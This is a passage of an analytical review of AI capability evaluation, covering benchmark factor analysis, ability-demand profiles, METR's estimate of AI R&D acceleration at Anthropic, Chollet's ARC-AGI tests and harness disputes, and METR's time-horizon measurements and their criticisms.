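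The choice of benchmarks also matters. Zhu's twelve are all text-based, because too few models had scores on the one benchmark that used images, and scores on similar tests tend to correlate. Factor analysis also detects only differences between systems. If every model scored zero on a memory benchmark, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did for long-term storage in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, the scores would not vary and so could not correlate with anything, and researchers would have to leave that benchmark out. The analysis could therefore show a strong general factor even if all the models shared a serious weakness.

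These explanations matter a lot for predicting how a model will do at unfamiliar work, but less for predicting scores on more benchmarks of the same kind, where the correlations are useful whatever causes them. Training a model on one skill and seeing which others improve would be better evidence than any correlation.

### Profiles of abilities

The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo distinguishes task-oriented evaluation, which measures success at particular tasks, from ability-oriented evaluation, which estimates abilities that a system would also use on other tasks. According to Meertens and colleagues, he recommends the first for specialised systems and the second for general ones. They doubt that the division is so clear. A specialised robot that works among people in a changing environment already needs broader abilities for its one job, and tests of that job alone may not show how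 it will behave when something goes wrong.

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026), which Hernández-Orallo also co-authored, explains ability-oriented evaluation with the example of a high jumper. If an athlete can reliably clear two metres and no more, a coach can predict that she will fail at three. Knowing that she cleared 85% of her jumps is much less useful unless the coach also knows the height of the bar. Most benchmarks report only the percentage of tasks a system completes, not how difficult those tasks were.

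*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou and colleagues, introduces ADeLe, a method for rating how much of each ability a question demands. Experts write a rubric for each ability, describing questions at each level of demand. A language model then uses the rubrics to rate large numbers of existing benchmark questions. Evaluators can estimate a system's level on an ability by finding the demand at which it begins to fail. They can then predict its success at a new task by comparing its levels with the task's demands.

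Suppose a task needs level 4 working memory and level 2 reasoning. A system with memory at 5 and reasoning at 3 should succeed, while one with memory at 3 and reasoning at 5 will probably fail. Both systems average 4, so an index that weights the two abilities equally would give them the same score.

Prunty and colleagues adapted the method to the workplace. They chose 18 abilities, including kinds of memory, planning, spatial understanding and communication, and rated demands from 0 to 5. Most adults could meet a demand at level 1, but only a small minority could at level 5. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six fields how important each ability was for their work activities. These activities relied on much the same core of abilities. The AI systems' performance varied more across abilities than across model families.

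That second result may explain how AI systems can be jagged while their scores correlate strongly. If all models are good and bad at roughly the same things, the better model will tend to be better at everything, and a single number will be enough to rank them well, though it will be a poor guide to which tasks any of them can do.

The method may be circular, because a language model rates the questions used to evaluate language models. Prunty and colleagues reply that the model only applies criteria that human experts wrote. A more practical limitation is that the employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it their work required. Because the resulting score is an average, it can also be high even if the system lacks an ability that the activity requires. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose which uses of AI to try out, not as a substitute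 for trying them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR used an index of this kind to estimate how much AI progress had sped up at Anthropic, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees, but the report's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR found that the index values of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means the company made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

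METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that is right, further progress could speed up research even more, and dangerous abilities could appear suddenly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

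Outsiders have little other evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

A ratio of two growth rates doesn't depend on the index's arbitrary zero or unit, but it does depend on how accurately the index joins old benchmarks to new ones. In the earlier example, ability rose by two units each year. Suppose an unsuitable harness had reduced the 2025 model's score on the hard benchmark from 27% to 12%. The benchmark's estimated difficulty would then be 4 instead of 3, and the 2026 model's estimated ability would be 5 instead of 4. The growth rate would seem to have risen by half, although neither the 2024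 nor the 2026 model had changed. A real index joins its benchmarks through many models, so one bad score has much less effect, but a problem that affected a whole class of tasks could still distort the trend.

The choice of models also affects the result. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and Infobae says METR's figure was higher because it included new models that the company had not released. The choice of benchmarks may matter more. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd discusses a difference between Anthropic's index and Epoch's, and guesses that Anthropic's contains more programming and agentic tasks while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics.

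METR acknowledges that the index focuses on tasks whose results are easy to check, which could make the acceleration look larger than it is. It adds that the index could also err in the other direction, because its growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI similarly warns that its own measures may not reflect progress on tasks that are harder to verify. Faster progress on checkable tasks should carry over to other tasks if a general ability produces most of the common factor, but it may not if the factor mostly reflects what developers train for. The figure of 1.9 is therefore much better evidence about well-specified tasks than about AI capability in general.

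## Generality as the ability to learn new tasks

If benchmark scores mostly reflect what developers train for, a test of general ability should use tasks that nobody has trained for. On this third view, a system is general if it can learn new tasks efficiently, regardless of how many it can already do. Chollet (2019) makes the best-known argument for this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, and created the first ARC puzzles to put it into practice.

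### Why skill is not enough

Chollet starts from the premise that developers can give a system any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge or adding training data. An engineer could build in knowledge by solving an IQ test and writing the answers into a program. To illustrate the use of training data, Chollet imagines a system with a table of game situations and a good action for each. In a new situation, the system takes the action listed for the most similar one in the table. With unlimited examples, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at anything else.

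His real-life example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

Skill alone doesn't show that a machine is intelligent. It is better evidence about a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. A chess program may owe its skill to its programmers, so its skill doesn't show that it can learn other things. Chollet concludes that researchers should measure how efficiently a system gains skill at tasks that neither it nor its developers prepared for. The condition has to cover the developers because otherwise an engineer could solve a puzzle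 and the program would get the credit.

The premises are convincing, but they show only that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, not that intelligence consists of efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts such learning as one sign of it. Chollet doesn't claim much more than that, since he offers his definition as a useful guide for research and allows that others may be valid. He also agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when skill is all someone wants, as with a program that only has to play chess.

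### The formula

In simplified form, Chollet's formula for the intelligence of a system is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task, and skill is the level the system has to reach. The full formula also averages over the ways training could go, and training that never brings the system up to the required level adds nothing.

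The other three quantities are measured relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program's information that the system has before it starts learning the task. Experience is the new, relevant information the system receives while learning. Information that the system fails to absorb and receives again counts twice. Difficulty is the share of the program's information that would still be missing given both the starting system and the simplest program that gets every training example right.

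Chollet illustrates difficulty with points on a line. The training examples are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it mislabels a later point, −0.1, whose label is "true". If the simplest rule that fitted the training examples always worked well enough on later points, the difficulty would be zero and the task would add nothing to the score.

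Suppose the shortest good program for a new game is 1,000 bits long. Two learners, G and H, each start with 200 of those bits, and the difficulty for both is 0.6. G learns the other 800 bits from practice the first time it sees them. Its priors are 0.2 and its experience is 0.8, so its ratio is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. H needs so much repetition that its experience adds up to 1,800 bits, so its ratio is 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.3. H ends up playing as well as G but is half as intelligent by this measure. A third system, J, has 900 of the 1,000 bits built in. At most 100 bits can be missing, so its difficulty and its ratio are both at most 0.1, even if it plays just as well.

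To use the formula on a real model, an evaluator would need the shortest program for each task, which no general method can find. The evaluator would also need to know how much of what the model had already learned was relevant to the task, and nobody knows this even roughly for a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Chollet accepts that fully measuring prior knowledge is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. The evaluator also has to choose the tasks and assign each a value. Chollet would choose tasks that matter to people, and rejects the single absolute scale of universal intelligence.

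### From puzzles to games

The first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. To keep priors equal, Chollet used no words or pictures of real objects. The puzzles rely only on "Core Knowledge", which some developmental psychologists think people are born with. It includes small numbers, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. To limit experience, Chollet gave few examples of each rule, made most of the puzzles by hand so that developers could not easily generate more, and kept 200 of them private.

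He also listed weaknesses, one of which was that a test-taker could not experiment. He suggested an interactive test, scored by how much feedback the test-taker needed before it could answer reliably. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids and made the rules more complex, so that a puzzle takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with interactive games.

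ARC Prize describes one of these games, tu93, as a maze with guards and moving patrols. As in every ARC-AGI-3 game, the player gets no instructions, only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few controls. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write its own software for tu93, Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added rules for combat, and then a model of how the patrols move.

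The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the designers checked that the games were new. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This test is a rough, practical version of the comparisons between programs in Chollet's formula.

A system's score on each level is the square of the ratio of the human baseline's number of actions to its own. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A system that plays the first three levels as efficiently as the human baseline and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that finishes all five with twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%. A low score can therefore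 mean either that a system failed to complete levels or that it completed them inefficiently.

The squared penalty is meant to discourage brute force. The winner of a 2025 preview competition was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and searched for winning combinations. The rules let an agent take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

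A score of 100% is also well above what an average person would get. The foundation's statement that humans can solve every game means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### The scores

Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on that test in May 2025. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%. Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3. Every frontier model tested at the benchmark's launch in March 2026 scored below 1%, and eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted harness.

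| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
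| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz gives the standard score for Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and quotes ARC Prize's standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Fable's 97.7% is probably an adapted result, because ARC Prize's results page lists it alongside the adapted score of GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether the harness belongs to the system

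Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points in the standard harness and loses by about two in the adapted one. Which model is the better learner therefore depends on whether one counts the harness as part of the system.

At launch, ARC Prize gave models only a short prompt and no tools, arguing that a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding". It had asked researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried those harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the harness carried over to one new game but not the other. This evidence is more mixed than the *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests when it treats the result as clear evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to new games.

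OpenAI's complaint in July 2026 was about memory rather than special tools. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to a record of its recent moves and its brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

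OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but Chollet largely accepted the argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that developers built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

This rule follows from his 2019 argument. A harness with hints about the games contains its developers' knowledge of them, which should count as priors, but a general-purpose memory contains no such knowledge. The adapted score is therefore the better measure of how well a deployed system learns. The standard score also depends on whether a model can write notes good enough to continue from, a skill that matters less in products that preserve the model's reasoning.

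Live Science reports criticism that rival developers cannot use Astra's adapter. This would be a serious problem if only OpenAI's models did well, but by November ARC Prize also listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%.

### Preparing for a test of novelty

A task stops being novel once developers can train models on similar ones. A developer who has never seen the secret ARC puzzles can still ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning and repeat this millions of times. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the foundation believes this happened with the first two tests, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours although the prompt never mentioned ARC or its colour code. This shows that the model was familiar with ARC data, but it doesn't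 show how much that familiarity raised its score.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Preparation may account for some of this difference, but the harness and the scoring rule explain a lot of it. With its memory settings turned on, the model scored 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, not far below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. The public games are easier than the private ones, so this score doesn't show how the model would have done on unfamiliar games.

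For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize published only 25 games, kept 110 private, and deliberately made the private ones different. Developers can still train for the format, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. ARC Prize credited the model's 30.2% score to better reasoning. But Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. It worked out the rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though the Witness results cannot show what data Anthropic used.

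Such training would not necessarily make the result meaningless. If practising on thousands of invented games made a model quick to learn any new game, its developers would have improved the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Many adults have also played enough video games to expect levels, lives and hidden rules. The meaning of the result depends on how far the improvement extends. The Witness results suggest that it did not extend very far for Opus 5, but they don't show whether the same is true of later models such as Astra.

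The cleanest evidence that a model can learn new tasks would come from the first results on a new format, before anyone could train for it. ARC-AGI-3 didn't provide this because its preview had made the format public eight months before the launch, and the launch scores came from a harness that discarded the models' reasoning.

### What the action count leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a system takes inside the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty. Training isn't counted either, so a model could match a person's number of actions after training on vastly more text and practice problems than anyone could get through in a lifetime.

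Chollet's formula also leaves out computation, time and energy, though he says evaluators could add them. It includes priors, whereas the action count covers only experience of the new game. The games avoid words and familiar objects, which makes many memorised facts useless, but a model can still use problem-solving methods it acquired in training. A score of 100% therefore shows that GPT-6.2 Astra needs no more experience of an unfamiliar game than the human baseline. Astra may still be a less efficient learner overall, so the score doesn't resolve Joscha Bach's objection about how much models have to read.

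The reply that evolution also gave humans a long period of training is weak on Chollet's account, because he argues that evolution passes on very little information, and only about stable features of the world. A better reply is that developers pay for training once, while the model can go on to learn any number of tasks. Someone who wants to give a system unfamiliar work cares mostly about how much more experience it will need. But running costs recur, and GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, compared with about $13 per attempted game for a human tester before bonuses.

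The action count also distinguishes less among strong models than its designers expected. ARC Prize had predicted that AI systems would need many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. Instead, it found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays within the range of human efficiency. Counting actions still exposes brute-force search, but models that understand the games differ mainly in which levels they complete.

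### Whether the puzzles predict useful work

Dhar and colleagues object that scores on such puzzles don't predict how well a model does what people want. They compared ARC scores with human preferences and with results on question answering, programming questions, and extracting names and other details from text. High ARC scores did not reliably go with high scores on these practical tasks. Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure performance across a wide range of tasks instead of trying to measure intelligence.

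The *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites the tests' history as evidence of their predictive power. For five years, developers made language models larger without much progress on ARC-AGI-1. Scores then rose sharply with OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, and the same kind of reasoning later made coding agents commercially useful. However, a test may detect an important new method without correctly ranking the models that use it, and a single success, recognised afterwards, is weak evidence of predictive power. Chollet himself wrote in 2019 that nobody had established what ARC scores predict, and called for statistical studies comparing them with performance on real tasks.

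Such studies would have to include unfamiliar tasks. Dhar and colleagues used common kinds of tasks, which a model can do well because its developers trained it on many similar examples. If Chollet is right, ARC scores should be most informative about tasks for which such examples are scarce, and comparing the scores with performance on routine question answering can't test that.

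## Human completion time as a measure of difficulty

Counting actions works for ARC-AGI-3 because its games all have similar controls, but it can't show whether a game is harder than drafting a contract or repairing a database. Human completion time offers a common unit because people can be timed on almost any task. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed rating whole systems this way. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. A one-minute AGI might answer questions about a short text better than most experts could in a minute. A one-month AGI would also have to beat experts at month-long projects, such as designing and writing a large program.

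This lets people estimate t instead of arguing over whether AGI has arrived. Someone still has to choose the tasks and the experts, and decide how many count as "most". A short time limit favours machines, because a model can write several pages while an expert is still reading the question. Experts catch up at longer time limits if they make better use of the extra time than models do.

The best-known measurement of this kind is METR's time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) cite Ngo's idea but measure something narrower. They timed skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then estimated an AI agent's 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can do, and the agent may finish much sooner than a person would.

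### How METR measures a time horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks. The shortest 66, such as choosing which of four files most likely contains a password, take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and range from about a minute to 30 hours. One of these, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and then write a program that does it. The other seven are open-ended machine learning problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench, which METR rates at eight hours each. Software scores every task.

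METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the HCAST tasks. These professionals had about five years of experience on average and worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. One very slow worker affects the geometric mean less. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no usable human time, so it estimated one.

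The RE-Bench problems have no natural end, because a better solution is always possible. METR sets their human completion time at eight hours, which is how long people had to work on them, and counts an AI run as a success if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. This method is close to Ngo's original comparison.

Each agent, meaning a model in a harness, attempted each task about eight times. METR then fitted a logistic curve to the results:

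P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that METR takes the difficulty from human times. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as going from one hour to two.

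METR plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates. Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249).

### What GPT-5's curve implies

In August 2025, METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted on the forum LessWrong. Two points are enough to determine the curve. Rearranging the formula gives:

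β = ln(P / (1 − P)) / ln(h / t)

For P = 0.8 and t = 25, the numerator is ln 4 = 1.386 and the denominator is ln(137 / 25) = 1.701, so β is 0.815.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 99%, ln 99 is 4.595, and dividing by 0.815 gives 5.64. GPT-5's horizon at 99% success is therefore 137 minutes divided by e^5.64, or about 29 seconds, compared with 137 minutes at 50% success.

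METR's tasks cannot support a 99% horizon, so the 29 seconds should not be read as a finding about GPT-5. In METR's list of limitations (2026), Thomas Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every range of lengths. The tasks would also need to be almost free of errors. If a faulty scoring program rejected correct answers on 2% of tasks at every length, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

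A 50% horizon also describes average success across tasks of that length, though it is easy to misread as the chance of success on each one. METR found that, of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again would help a user only with the tasks in the mixed group.

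### Constant failure rates

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model. Suppose that for every minute a task would take a person, an AI agent has the same small chance of making a mistake that ruins the attempt. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent failed at a constant rate over the length of a task, a 50% chance of success at one-hour tasks would imply a 25% chance at two-hour tasks and 12.5% at three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would always be log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 times its 50% horizon, which for GPT-5 would be 44 minutes instead of the actual 25.

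| Human time | GPT-5 on METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 44 minutes | 72% | 80% |
| 137 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |
| 24 hours | 13% | Below 0.1% |

METR's curve is lower than Ord's model predicts for short tasks and higher for long ones. The most likely reason is that tasks differ in more than length. Suppose half of all tasks suit GPT-5 and half don't, and that its failure rate is constant within each half. Suppose also that it has a 50% chance of completing 22-hour tasks of the kind that suits it, but only 36-minute tasks of the other kind. Averaged over both kinds, it would succeed on 80% of 25-minute tasks and 50% of 137-minute tasks, which matches METR's figures. Ord's model could therefore be right about each kind of task but wrong about a mixture of them. GPT-5 always completed some tasks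 and never completed others, as one would expect from such a mixture.

Agents can also recover from mistakes, which a model with a constant rate of fatal errors leaves out. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them it kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later o1 did this in 2 of 32 failed runs.

The mismatch grew during 2025. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

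| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 93 min |

The falling ratio may mean that newer models have become more uneven, solving some very long tasks while still failing some short ones. But the fitting method could also produce it. Because the curve has only two parameters, unexpected successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model does no worse on short tasks. Kwa warns that the 80% horizon is therefore not an independent measurement. I would hesitate to draw much from a trend across four models.

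### Whether longer tasks are harder

Tasks that take humans longer are harder for AI systems on average, at least within METR's suite. The logarithm of human completion time explained about 83% of the variation in success rates averaged across models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that announced the paper, attributes this to agents having trouble stringing many steps together, even though they usually had the skills and knowledge for each step.

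Human completion time is a much poorer guide to how difficult an individual task is for AI, as GPT-5's varied results on tasks of similar length show. When one model did better on a task than its length would predict, other models tended to do so too. The correlation averaged 0.40, so something besides length evidently makes some tasks easier for AI.

A task can be very hard even if the people who succeed at it finish quickly. For example, a geometry puzzle might become simple once the solver draws one unusual line, which one person in twenty sees in about five minutes and the others never see. METR's method would rate this puzzle at about five minutes, the same as a routine change to a settings file, because it averages only the successful times and doesn't count how many people failed.

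Only 286 of 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and METR left the failures out of its time estimates. Kwa says this is because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but accepts that the estimates would be longer if a failed four-hour attempt were treated as evidence that the task takes more than four hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%.

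Long tasks can also be easy. METR's rule that a task must not split trivially into independent pieces excludes simple repetition, but some easy work can't be split. One example is squaring a six-digit number, keeping the last six digits, and repeating this with the result 10,000 times, because each step depends on the one before. At two minutes a step, a person with pencil and paper would need more than 300 hours, but a person with a laptop could write a program for it in a few minutes. Human completion time therefore depends on the permitted tools as well as the task, and METR is right to give people and agents the same tools. Even then, a task may take people a long time just because they read slowly. Someone might need a week to find out from a 3,000-page manual how two settings interact, but a model can read the manual in minutes.

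*The "Length" of "Horizons"* argues that different kinds of difficulty may have no common unit. Its examples include digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel, factoring the first trillion digits of π, persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine, and discovering the laws of electromagnetism. The canal has a meaningful human completion time, even if it is absurdly long, but a typical expert might never persuade Putin, however long they had. A time horizon makes sense only for tasks that suitably skilled people can be expected to finish.

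SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices, is also an exception within software. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, yet OpenAI found no correlation between the price and a model's success rate. Kwa reports this result and admits to not knowing the reason.

Completion time also depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real problems from METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. So the 137 minutes for GPT-5 should be read as the time needed by someone new to a project. If the same ratios held, a maintainer might finish such a task in 8 to 27 minutes.

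### Criticisms of the human times and the tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes the most sweeping criticism, that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Witkin objects mainly to the human completion times. METR found its HCAST workers mainly through its employees' professional networks and had only about three successful attempts per task. It also paid them $50–100 an hour, so a slower worker earned more.

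Witkin also describes bonuses for success and for being the fastest, which reduced the incentive to work slowly. On a task that takes four hours on average, a worker paid $100 an hour would earn $200 extra for succeeding and another $400 for being the fastest, while wasting an hour would bring in only $100. But a worker with no hope of being the fastest would still have gained by slowing down.

METR has not answered Witkin by name, but Kwa's list addresses the same issues. Kwa concedes that individual horizons are imprecise and that top engineers would be faster than the people METR timed, but argues that the growth rate holds despite such errors. If everyone took 50% longer than necessary, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between workers could move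 horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The defence fails if the error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger workers to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Tom Cunningham of METR also worries that most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. If METR has misjudged those, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

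Witkin's second complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals, limited resources and coordination with others. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline result.

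The paper replies that progress was about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points for both the messier and the tidier half between January 2023 and May 2025. This is good evidence about the trend, but it doesn't rebut Witkin's point about the level, and it is weak evidence about work messier than anything in the suite. OpenAI's internal data are consistent with both the upward trend and Witkin's point. The company's *Research acceleration* estimates that success on real research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

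Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, and nearly two thirds of the task families that Witkin could check carry some risk of this. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but that doesn't help with solutions that were already public. The experiment on METR's own software is a better response to the concern. Those problems were not public, and the agents did about as well on them as one would expect from the contractors' times, though the experiment was small.

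### Reliability and the limits of the suite

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects mainly to the 50% threshold. He was responding to METR's May 2026 estimate that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of around 16 hours. Some commentators had said that the model had "broken" the graph by solving nearly everything in the suite. Marcus replied that it had done so only by a standard that allows failure half the time. At 80%, the suite could still measure progress, and nobody had data for 95% or 99%. He also noted that the graph covers only software work, and that some of the progress may come from tools such as code interpreters rather than the models.

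METR agrees with most of this. Kwa writes that some work isn't worth automating unless the success rate is above 98%, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can hand every task shorter than two hours to a model. METR's main argument for using 50% is that it is easier to measure and gives the same trend. Between 2019 and early 2025, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. But both horizons come from the same two-parameter curves, so their agreement is a little weaker as evidence that the trend is the same at both success rates.

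Marcus was right about the 80% success level. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from METR's chart that Mythos Preview has a time horizon of about 4 hours at that level, which METR's task suite could still measure. METR tests a model and its harness together, so its time horizons can't be used to tell which of them improved.

Timothy B. Lee (2026) made a different objection in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, published a month before the Mythos result. To find the limit of what a model can do, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Lee's example is Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. He concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artifact. David Rein of METR had already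 said much the same on Twitter: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

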